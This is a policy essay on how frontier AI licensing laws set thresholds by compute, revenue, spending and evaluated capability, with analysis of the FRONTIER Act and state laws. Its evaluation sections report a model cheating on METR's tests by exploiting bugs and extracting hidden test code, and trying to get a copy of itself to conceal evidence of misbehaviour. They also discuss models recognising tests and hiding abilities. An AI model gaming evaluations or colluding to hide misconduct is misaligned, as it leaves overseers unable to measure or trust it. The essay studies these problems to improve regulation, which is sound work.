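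Developers teach models to reason partly through reinforcement learning, and a well-drafted law can count the compute this uses. Inference compute, which users pay for later, is much harder to include. The EU AI Act refers to the cumulative compute used for a model's training, and Caputo thinks regulators would have to stretch this phrase quite far to cover the new sources of capability. He suggests that they also monitor inference compute, data and new algorithms.

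High inference costs offer limited protection against misuse. A company that answers millions of questions a day has to keep the cost of each answer low, but someone planning an attack may need only a few good answers and be willing to pay more for them. A regulator that uses training compute to decide which models to test should therefore have evaluators give those models plenty of time to reason.

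### Revising the threshold

The two kinds of drift require opposite corrections, because the threshold has to fall to keep covering a fixed dangerous capability and rise to keep covering only the leading developers. A power to raise thresholds, such as the one in the FRONTIER Act, helps only with the second kind of drift.

Drafters therefore have to decide what each threshold is for. Duties that address a known danger, such as help with biological weapons, need a threshold that can be lowered, while duties meant for models with abilities nobody has seen before need one that rises as frontier models use more compute. A tiered law can include both, but a uniform regime with a single compute threshold can include only one.

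*Scheduled revision* is the simplest fix. California's SB 53 requires an annual reassessment, while Casper and colleagues suggest quarterly or half-yearly updates. At g = 6, a threshold meant to track a fixed capability would be six times too high after a year without revision, 2.4 times too high after six months and 1.6 times too high after three. More frequent revisions keep the threshold more accurate but give developers less time to plan.

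Pistillo and colleagues cite a survey of US federal agencies in which all the agencies said periodic reviews had improved their rules at least some of the time. Agencies were more likely to carry out reviews when they had a clear interval, so the law should name one. Congress could also let the regulator change a threshold first and take public comments afterwards, without the usual notice and comment period beforehand. Congress would have to grant these powers explicitly, because the Supreme Court has stopped requiring courts to defer to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

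A law could instead adjust the threshold automatically. *Effective compute* works like an inflation adjustment, converting each run into the equivalent amount of compute in a base year. Suppose the law sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP at 2026 efficiency and a developer uses 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028. If g, the yearly multiplier for efficiency, is 3, the run counts as 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the threshold. If g is 6, it counts as 3.6 × 10²⁶, which is well above it. Both values are plausible, so the developer would have strong grounds to contest the regulator's choice. Pistillo and colleagues note that experts have not agreed on how to calculate effective compute.

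The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and it combines this threshold with other tests. The European Commission can amend the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The Act's preamble mentions algorithmic improvements as a reason to do so. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators, so it can respond if compute becomes the wrong thing to measure. Bommasani and colleagues consider that flexibility essential.

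The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can therefore try to rebut the presumption that it has such capabilities by showing that it is less capable than the leading models. This gives developers of weaker models a way to avoid the requirements as the frontier advances, but they must prove their case with capability evaluations. Caputo expects the compute figure to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because the Commission has limited staff and needs a clear cutoff.

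*A frontier-relative threshold* could also use compute, for example by covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. The regulator would need reports from every leading developer to identify that run, and would have to publish a fixed number in advance so that others could plan. That number could be wrong if the regulator didn't know about a larger foreign or secret run.

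Such a threshold should keep the number of licensees steadier, but the gap between it and the compute needed for a given dangerous capability grows faster than it would with a fixed threshold. Suppose the largest run is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and grows fourfold each year. The threshold starts at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and reaches 8 × 10²⁶ after two years. At g = 6, a capability that initially required 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP then requires only 1.4 × 10²⁴, less than 1/500 of the new threshold. A relative threshold is therefore suitable for a top tier aimed at unknown capabilities, but not as the only condition for needing a license.

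### The case for compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that the thresholds are inaccurate. Belfield writes that regulating by capability would be more direct, but that a model's capabilities often become known too late to prevent theft or misuse. A compute threshold lets the regulator set security duties and plan tests in time. It was always meant to rise so that it covered only a few companies.

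Pistillo and colleagues likewise describe compute as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that regulators should not use compute alone and that it may work best as an inexpensive initial screen. A developer that crossed the compute threshold would have to report its plans, protect the model weights during training and run basic tests. Regulators would then use other evidence to decide whether it also had to meet the most expensive duties.

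A filter can be quite inexact if its mistakes in one direction do little harm. A developer whose weak model crosses the threshold has to file reports and run some tests, and can then show that the model does not belong in a higher tier. A dangerous model below the threshold may get no second check. This favours a low threshold with modest duties, but the forecast number of models limits how low it can go, since a regulator that sets it at 10²⁵ FLOP may have hundreds to screen by 2028.

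Belfield acknowledged that his case would be much weaker if scaling stopped working, if developers could easily spread training across many sites, or if algorithms improved significantly. The estimates of g suggest that algorithms are already improving significantly. His argument still works better for leaders than for followers, because the first company to reach a new capability usually needs a very large run, which a compute filter will catch. Within one or two years, followers may need only a tenth of the compute, so the regulator has roughly that long to learn what the capability is and find another way to cover it.

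## Developer revenue and spending as triggers

Many frontier AI laws and bills combine a compute threshold with a measure of company size. Training compute determines whether the law covers a developer, and the developer's revenue or spending determines how much the law requires of it. Most of these laws and bills don't require AI developers to hold a license, but a licensing law could use the same triggers.

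### The argument for regulating developers rather than models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue from four premises that the law should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses of them.

Training compute is a poor proxy for what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the thresholds in California's SB 1047. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect training compute to become harder to define. For example, if a model keeps learning while customers use it, a law has to specify whether all that use counts as training.

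Much of the risk comes from how a company behaves. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish an internal safety check. Two of its models might also be dangerous only when combined, such as a capable agent without knowledge of biological threats and a weaker model with that knowledge.

*Leading companies change more slowly than their models.* A trigger based on the company should therefore need fewer updates, and legislators without technical training can follow it more easily. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with drug makers. A failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug already shipped rarely becomes riskier because of what its maker does later. US law often regulates the bank as a whole but approves drugs one at a time.

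*A high spending threshold exempts small companies.* It also lets a regulator with few technical staff focus on the five to ten US firms at the frontier.

One sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Because it counts planned spending, duties could start before a new company trained its first model. A covered developer might report its models' new capabilities at regular intervals, so nobody would have to decide what counts as a new model.

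The point about company behaviour is the most convincing, but it mainly supports company-wide duties. A law could impose those duties on any developer that had trained a single model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this could be a sensible intermediate step. The claim that company triggers need fewer updates is weaker, because spending thresholds too lose accuracy as algorithms improve. A legal definition of AI spending also creates accounting disputes.

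They consider the objection that a developer might split its spending among several companies to keep each below the threshold. They reply that courts already look through such arrangements in bankruptcy, labour and banking law, and that the trick would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. They worry more that models well behind the frontier could become able to help people make biological weapons. In that case, they argue, the largest developers would still need their own rules, but they write that "we do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate everyone else. A spending trigger is therefore not enough for a licensing law that aims to control a known danger wherever it appears.

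### State laws and the June 2026 federal draft

California, New York and Illinois already divide developers into two tiers by revenue. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which borrowed heavily from the state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the three state laws, and Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) gives California's revenue threshold and the start date of Illinois's audits. The draft and all three state laws set their compute threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

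| Law or draft | Lower tier | Line for the upper tier | Duties the upper tier adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Transparency reports; incident reports within 15 days | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Published framework for managing catastrophic risk |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours | Much the same as California's | Framework; filings on ownership |
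| Illinois SB 315 | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours | Much the same as California's | Framework; filings on ownership; annual outside audit from 2028 |
| Great American AI Act draft | Same duties and deadline as California, but only for developers with more than $50 million in revenue | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Framework; review by an independent verification organization (IVO) every six months |

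An IVO is a private assessor that the government licenses to judge developers' risk controls. The federal draft is therefore a licensing scheme for assessors, not developers.

Revenue is easy to measure, and accountants already audit it. It also indicates roughly how much a company can afford to spend on compliance and how many customers could misuse its models. But it is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, especially an unreleased one.

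Fines in these laws don't rise with revenue. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for later violations, and the federal draft allows $1 million per violation for each day it continues. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.002% for one with $50 billion in revenue. A drafter who uses revenue to set tiers could also use it to set penalties.

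### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned the safety part of their draft into a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It has three tiers and adds a spending test to the revenue test. Both tests use totals for the previous 36 months, so the $50 million revenue threshold averages about $17 million a year.

| Tier | Test | Duties it adds |
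|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Transparency report for each new or substantially modified model it deploys; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Published risk framework; annual audit; reports on risks from internal use, normally every three months; registration and a fee |
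| Very large frontier developer | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuous assessment by an IVO, with a report at least every six months |

The duties are cumulative, so a very large developer must also do everything the lower tiers require.

A large developer's auditor checks each year whether the company has followed its own framework. The IVO judges whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards are good enough, which under the bill means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A large developer could pass its audit with a fairly weak framework, although the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements. The June draft required an IVO for every developer above its $500 million threshold. A company that earns $600 million a year and spends $1 billion a year on AI would have needed an IVO under that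 draft, but would need only the audit under the July bill.

If the IVO finds a weakness, the developer has 14 days to explain in writing what it has done or will do about it. The IVO then has seven days to say whether the response is adequate. The bill as introduced gives officials no clear power to order corrections unless the risk is imminent.

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current registration statement on file. This makes registration a little like a license, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives the regulator no safety grounds for rejecting it.

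The bill sorts developers into tiers by compute, revenue and spending, and no test result moves a developer from one tier to another. Capability evaluations matter later, when an IVO judges whether safeguards are adequate or the government considers an emergency order. Saxena (2026) described the tiers differently in the press article *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, writing that the bill "would set obligations according to what a system can do".

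Emergency orders can apply to all three tiers. If the Secretary of Commerce preliminarily determines that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary can issue a provisional order suspending its development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed. Developers cannot challenge the provisional order in court until a final order follows, except on constitutional grounds. Anthropic's 2026 draft bill uses the same damage and casualty figures to define such a risk, but requires a judge to agree before the government can stop a model.

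### A developer that spends $12 billion and earns $30 million

Suppose a company raises money from investors, spends $12 billion on AI over 36 months and trains a model well above 10²⁶ FLOP. It uses the model to speed up its own research and earns $30 million from a few consulting contracts. Its spending exceeds the FRONTIER Act's $10 billion threshold, but its revenue is below $50 million, so it stays in the lowest tier.

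The company would not have to write a risk framework, hire an auditor, register or report on its internal use. The bill puts cybersecurity for model weights in the framework, so it would not require the company to protect its weights either. The company would have to produce a transparency report only once it made the model available to outsiders for something other than development or testing. The only risk assessments the report would have to include are those made under a framework, which the company would not need to have. Its main continuing duty would be to report serious incidents.

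If revenue rose to $51 million, the company would move into the large tier and need an annual audit. It would not need an IVO until it earned more than $5 billion. A company with the same spending and $4.9 billion in revenue would still be in the middle tier.

This company would be in the lower tier in California, New York and Illinois, and exempt under the June draft, which required more than $50 million in revenue for any frontier duties. The July bill is stricter on this point because it moved the $50 million condition from the entry threshold to the middle tier. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger, which has no revenue condition, would cover the company in full because $12 billion over three years averages $4 billion a year. The gap therefore comes from adding a revenue test rather than from regulating companies as such.

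The best defence of the revenue test is that a company with few customers gives few people the chance to misuse its models. But low revenue doesn't prevent theft, or harm from an unreleased model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. Cost is also a weak defence, since a $1 million annual audit would take 0.025% of this company's yearly AI spending.

A revenue test can also leave out a new product. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security power to slow or shut down certain systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, if an operator offering the system to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Under that wording, a system with no sales in the previous year would be exempt, however capable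 it was.

Removing the revenue condition from the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers would close the gap. Letting either revenue or AI spending trigger those tiers would also work, but it would bring in high-revenue companies that spend little on AI. Another option is to use company value, as Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act does. It would require AI companies to hold federal charters, renewable every 10 years, and companies valued at $1 billion or more would also need congressional approval. A company able to spend $12 billion would almost certainly meet that test regardless of its revenue, although investors may value a private company only every year or two.

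### A power to raise thresholds but not lower them

Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, increase the compute, revenue and spending thresholds. It gives no power to lower them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* also mentions only increases, so the omission is probably deliberate.

The power does not fit its stated purpose. The Under Secretary must set each threshold to best cover developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the others. The Under Secretary must also take better algorithms and hardware into account, but those improvements can call for a lower threshold.

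Suppose the first company to reach some dangerous capability spends $10 billion over three years, earns more than $5 billion and is in the top tier. The table shows how the cost of matching that capability would fall at two of the rates of algorithmic progress discussed earlier, with the same yearly hardware gain of 1.3 times.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Cost of matching the capability after one year | After two years |
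|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $2.6 billion | $660 million |
| 6 times | $1.3 billion | $160 million |

A follower that spent only these amounts would fall short of the top tier after one year and the middle tier after two, however much revenue it had. Actual development spending would probably fall more slowly, because it includes salaries and other costs that do not shrink with training runs, but only Congress could lower the spending threshold.

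Raising the compute threshold does more than exempt weak models, because the entire bill uses the same definition of a frontier model. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10²⁷ FLOP, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ would no longer trigger incident reports, and the Secretary could no longer issue an emergency order against it under the bill. A drafter can avoid this by setting separate compute thresholds for cheap and expensive duties.

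A mistaken increase might also be hard to reverse. The Under Secretary could argue that repealing the regulation restores the number in the statute, but a developer could reply that the law permits only increases. New thresholds apply no sooner than 180 days after publication, and reviews are required only every two years.

There is a reasonable case for limiting a regulator's power to lower thresholds, because the regulator could use it to cover ever smaller companies without a vote in Congress. A law could allow reductions only after a published finding that cheaper models have reached a specific dangerous capability, or it could cap the size of each reduction.

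### What counts as the company's money

The FRONTIER Act adds up the revenue and spending of a developer and its affiliates. A small AI laboratory owned by a large technology group could be in the top tier because of its parent's revenue. A minority investor that does not control the laboratory would not count as an affiliate, however much it had invested.

The bill defines affiliates as companies that control one another "through an intermediary" and does not mention direct control. Read literally, the definition might not cover a subsidiary that the developer owns directly, which is the most common kind. Adding "directly or indirectly" would fix this.

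The spending definition is more carefully written. It counts money whether the company expenses it immediately or spreads it over several years, so chip purchases count when the company pays for them. But only the share spent on AI development counts, so a company that uses the same chips for training and for serving customers still has to divide their cost.

Spending on security and evaluation also counts toward the threshold. A developer at $980 million that spent another $30 million on protecting its weights would cross the $1 billion line and could move to a higher tier because of that spending. Developers near the line would therefore have a reason to cut security. Excluding spending that only reduces risk would remove that reason, and Casper and colleagues suggested the same exclusion for training costs.

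Donated computing is harder to deal with, because a laboratory given free use of a data centre by a government or an investor may not have "paid or incurred" anything. The AI Kill Switch Act values training computation at US cloud prices, which would put a dollar figure on donated computing and on chips the developer already owns.

### Foreign developers and open-weight releases

The FRONTIER Act applies to any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", and it does not limit the revenue or spending it counts to the US share. A French or Chinese company that sold a frontier model to Americans would be in the same tier as a US company with the same worldwide figures. Checking those figures would be much harder if the company were private and kept its records abroad, and fines would have little effect on a company with no US assets. The compute threshold may also exclude Chinese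 competitors regardless of their finances, since the estimates cited earlier put all their released models below it.

A company that publishes its model weights for free usually earns less than one that sells access, so revenue tests can place lighter duties on developers whose releases nobody can undo. The bill partly addresses this by listing the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification. A developer that first sold access to a model and later published the weights would have to publish a new transparency report if the change required a new assessment of catastrophic risk, but it would not move up a tier.

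An emergency order could still stop the original developer from distributing the weights any further, and could extend to modified versions.

The bill is less clear about companies that modify someone else's open model. It counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A startup that lightly fine-tuned an open model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP might therefore count as a frontier developer. The revenue and spending tests would at least keep it out of the upper tiers. A better rule would also set a minimum amount of additional compute, as SB 1047 did.

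### The FRONTIER Act in December 2026

The bill has changed direction since it was introduced on July 23. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described it then as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader June draft. A safety group had already criticised that draft for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). After the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, asked for rules on containing models and for a committee vote in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In mid-September, Obernolte still hoped for a hearing in November and said a combined AI package could reach the House floor in December.

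On November 19 Trahan published an outline of revisions that would expand independent verification, let federal officials order developers to fix inadequate safeguards, and change how the bill affects state law. The full text was still unavailable on November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The change on state law could affect what developers in the lowest tier must do. As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. California requires a developer that earns $600 million a year and has spent $900 million on AI over three years to publish a risk framework. The FRONTIER Act would put that developer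 in the lowest tier, where it would not need one. If the federal bill displaced California's law, the developer would no longer have to publish a framework. Trahan's revision would keep state laws that protect the public better than the federal bill does.

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by December 2, when Keith reported on the dispute over state powers in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House where Democrats hold at least 259 seats, by the count in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

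## Evaluated capability as a trigger, and whether it makes licensing depend on evaluations

A company with little revenue can train a dangerous model, and better algorithms let followers build one with less compute. A capability trigger deals with both problems by placing a model in a tier according to what it can do. On November 30, 2026, two leading developers called for capability thresholds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei (2026) outlined principles for a frontier AI law that would govern the pace of development as well as testing and audits. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would rather block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety than cap compute. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and he suggested no values. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the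 future* also proposes that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold.

### The dependence argument

The main objection to capability tiers rests on four premises:

1. Licensing is meant to protect the public even when tests miss a danger.
2. A law that scales duties to risk needs a measure of risk.
3. In practice, that measure is mostly capability evaluation.
4. A low result brings lighter duties.

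If all four are true, failing to detect a danger also removes safeguards. Suppose two countries license a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon, and the tests in both countries miss this. Under one country's uniform law, the developer still has to protect the weights against insiders, undergo a deep audit and monitor its customers. The other country uses capability tiers, so the model goes into the lowest tier and the developer can drop all three safeguards.

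The premise about the purpose of licensing is partly true, since Anderljung and colleagues wanted precautions to begin before anyone knew what a model could do. But the decision to allow a release has nearly always relied on tests, and under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, an 80% benchmark score could also determine who needed a permit.

A tiered law needs a measure of risk only if it assigns tiers by risk. The FRONTIER Act does not use test results to assign tiers, so the argument that tiering makes licensing depend on evaluations does not apply to it. However, its revenue test can place a company that spends heavily in the lowest tier.

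Capability evaluation is indeed the usual measure of AI risk, as the companies' own policies show. The last premise, that a low result brings lighter duties, holds only if the drafter writes the rules that way, and two of the main replies to the argument propose writing them differently.

### Company capability levels as voluntary tiers

AI companies have used voluntary capability tiers for several years. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and it now has two main levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines Critical for cybersecurity. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

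Anthropic's first policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter measures at each level. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) treated these levels as a measurement model, in which the company infers catastrophic risk, which it can't observe directly, from test results. The levels would be valid if they reflected the real risk and reliable if different evaluators assigned the same level to the same model.

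Kasirzadeh doubted both. The policy assessed each model separately, so it could miss dangerous combinations. It left the levels from ASL-4 upward undefined. It also relied on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things, and the results depend on the testers' skill and imagination. Finally, it did not hold the developer accountable for placing a model in a lower level than its risk warranted. Kasirzadeh suggested tying a developer's financial obligations to the accuracy of its classifications. Her analysis covers only version 1.0 of the policy, but any system in which a company assigns its own tier needs some way to hold the company accountable for setting it too low.

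A company can also rewrite its own tiers. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began revising its framework after an unreleased model, Astra, came close to the Critical cyber level. The revision does not necessarily weaken the rules, since OpenAI also added monitoring that adds about 20% in computing overhead. Still, a developer that has just reached a threshold should not redraw it alone, and a statute would prevent that.

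### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how long a software task a model can handle. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it has a 50% chance of success. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

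In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's interim submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

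Suppose a law puts every model with a time horizon above 24 hours in the upper tier. METR's figures would then place GPT-5.6 Sol as follows:

| How METR scores the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Lower |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Upper |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None reported | Upper |

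The lowest figure is about the same as that for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, as Transformer points out. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. A drafter who chose the standard method would still have to specify whether the central estimate or the top of the interval counts, because the interval runs from well below the 24-hour threshold to well above it.

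The standard method counts each cheating attempt as a failure, so a model that cheats more gets a shorter time horizon. Under a licensing law, that could put it in a lower tier, even though the cheating demonstrates some skill at breaking software. METR also thinks that prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats, so rewording the instructions could move a model into a different tier.

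METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Experts could thus judge whether a model meets a threshold when the score is inconclusive, although a developer would find it easier to challenge their judgement in court than a clear number.

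The uncertainty also predates the cheating problem. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. A four-hour threshold would have fallen inside that range.

### How OpenAI assigned the Critical level to Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra. It based this judgment on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. In mid-August it still had only preliminary evidence, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It assigned the Critical level on September 1, 25 days after the announcement.

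OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the test material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws in the process.

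Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and operating system. It built one attack that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control.

With Astra, the evaluations identified the danger before release, which is evidence that they have some use. But it is easier to show that a model has an ability than to rule one out, so a legislator can learn little from Astra about how often tests miss a dangerous ability.

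A law would also have to specify which duties apply while the level is undecided. OpenAI imposed stricter controls at once, including isolated test environments, limited network access and better protection for the weights, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet them. If a statute applied top-tier duties only to models already shown to be Critical, none of these measures would have been required until September 1.

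### Flawed tests, saturated tests and models that recognise a test

Some test errors matter more than others. An inflated score puts a model in too high a tier and wastes the developer's money, while a score that is too low subjects the model to weaker requirements than its capabilities warrant. Contamination usually inflates a score.

A bug that exposes the answer to a test item raises a model's score, as it would have done for GPT-5.6 Sol if METR had not checked for cheating. An item that rejects correct solutions lowers the score. If a law sets the threshold for its higher tier at 80% and a tenth of the items reject every correct solution, a model that can solve 88% of the tasks will score about 79% and stay in the lower tier.

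Small tests add random error. On a test of 20 independent tasks, a model that succeeds 85% of the time would score below 80% in about 17% of attempts. More tasks would reduce this error but would not correct the faulty items.

A test is saturated when models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish them. ExploitBench could not show how far Astra exceeded the ability needed for a perfect score. METR's tasks have a similar limit, since 270 hours is well beyond the range where METR trusts its suite. If a statute named either test, the regulator would soon be unable to tell a dangerous model from a far more dangerous one. OpenAI's replacement will also become less reliable, because later models may train on public write-ups of the same 20 flaws. A legislator should therefore define the dangerous ability in the statute and let the regulator choose and replace the tests.

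Evaluation awareness is harder to fix. A model that recognises a test might hide an ability or behave better than it would in ordinary use. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected this behaviour. If a future model showed much less of it, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional evaluation before release could not settle whether it had, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

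None of this shows that GPT-5.6 Sol hid its abilities, and its cheating suggests it was trying to score higher. The concern is mainly about later models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models to become more aware of when they are being tested and alignment audits to become less effective.

### Perplexity as a capability measure

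Pachocki has proposed a trigger that does not require anyone to design a test for each danger. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text or code. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. Its log-perplexity is the average, over a body of text it has not trained on, of:

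−ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

Lower scores are better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token, and 0.76 to 47%.

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main dataset and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI saw powerful abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerge below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further abilities between 0.68 and 0.7. He acknowledges that it wasn't obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. This is a good argument for some general measure of capability, because a regulator can't commission a test for a danger that nobody has thought of.

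Perplexity would make a poor sole trigger, though. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) lists weaknesses that Pachocki raised: developers use different datasets, the score does not translate directly into performance on tasks, and step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. Training compute also fails to capture the capability gained from such reasoning.

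InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. A regulator that wanted to use perplexity would need its own secret dataset and a way to run every licensee's model on it. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations. A licensing law could use perplexity together with compute to set a provisional tier, but perplexity could not show that a model lacks a particular dangerous ability.

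### What the Oxford memo would measure besides capability

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative convened experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to work out how risk tiers should function. The resulting memo, *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), defines tiers as categories based on expected harm, each with safeguards chosen in advance. It notes that companies have so far mostly assigned tiers through capability evaluations, partly because these are simple to run.

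It lists several drawbacks. A model can be strong in one area and weak in a closely related one, so tests may miss its most dangerous ability. A capability score does not measure how much harm would follow if the safeguards failed. And evaluations give only a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools or more effort may bring out further capabilities.

Caputo and colleagues would therefore add estimates of how skilled the likely users are, which groups want to cause harm, and how easily those groups could steal the weights or get past the safeguards. Governments would supply some of this information, because AI companies are badly placed to assess terrorist groups.

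An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose two developers have equally capable models. Each year there is a 10% chance that a dangerous group tries to use such a model for an attack that would cost $100 billion, and the model's help would raise the group's chance of success by 20 percentage points. If the group has a 50% chance of getting past the first developer's safeguards, that model's expected harm is:

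10% × 50% × 20% × $100 billion = $1 billion a year

If the second developer's safeguards cut the 50% to 5%, the expected harm falls to $100 million. A capability test would put both models in the same tier, although one carries ten times the expected harm of the other.

The additional estimates broaden the measure of risk, but it still depends on capability evaluations. If testers estimate the model's help at 2 percentage points when the true figure is 20, both results will be ten times too low. The additional estimates therefore weaken the premise that tiers depend mostly on capability evaluation, but do not refute it.

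The memo recommends numerical estimates where possible, representative scenarios where not, and tiers based on capability alone only as a last resort. Cybersecurity suits numerical estimates best because smaller attacks should come before larger ones and companies already report many attacks. Loss of control is much harder to quantify, so a legislator could reasonably trust a cyber tier more than a loss-of-control tier.

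Caputo and colleagues also recommend safety buffers, which move borderline models into the higher tier. The buffer should be wider where measurements are less certain and at higher tiers. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the top of METR's standard interval was about 3.5 times the central estimate. Dividing the hypothetical 24-hour line by 3.5 gives a buffered line of about 6.8 hours, so even the lowest estimate of 11.3 hours would put the model in the upper tier. Because such a buffer is based on uncertainty that testers can measure, it offers little protection against an ability they never thought to test.

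### When relief is worth the risk of a false low

No test will eliminate false lows, so a drafter has to decide how many to tolerate. Lighter duties for a model are worth granting only if:

p × L < C

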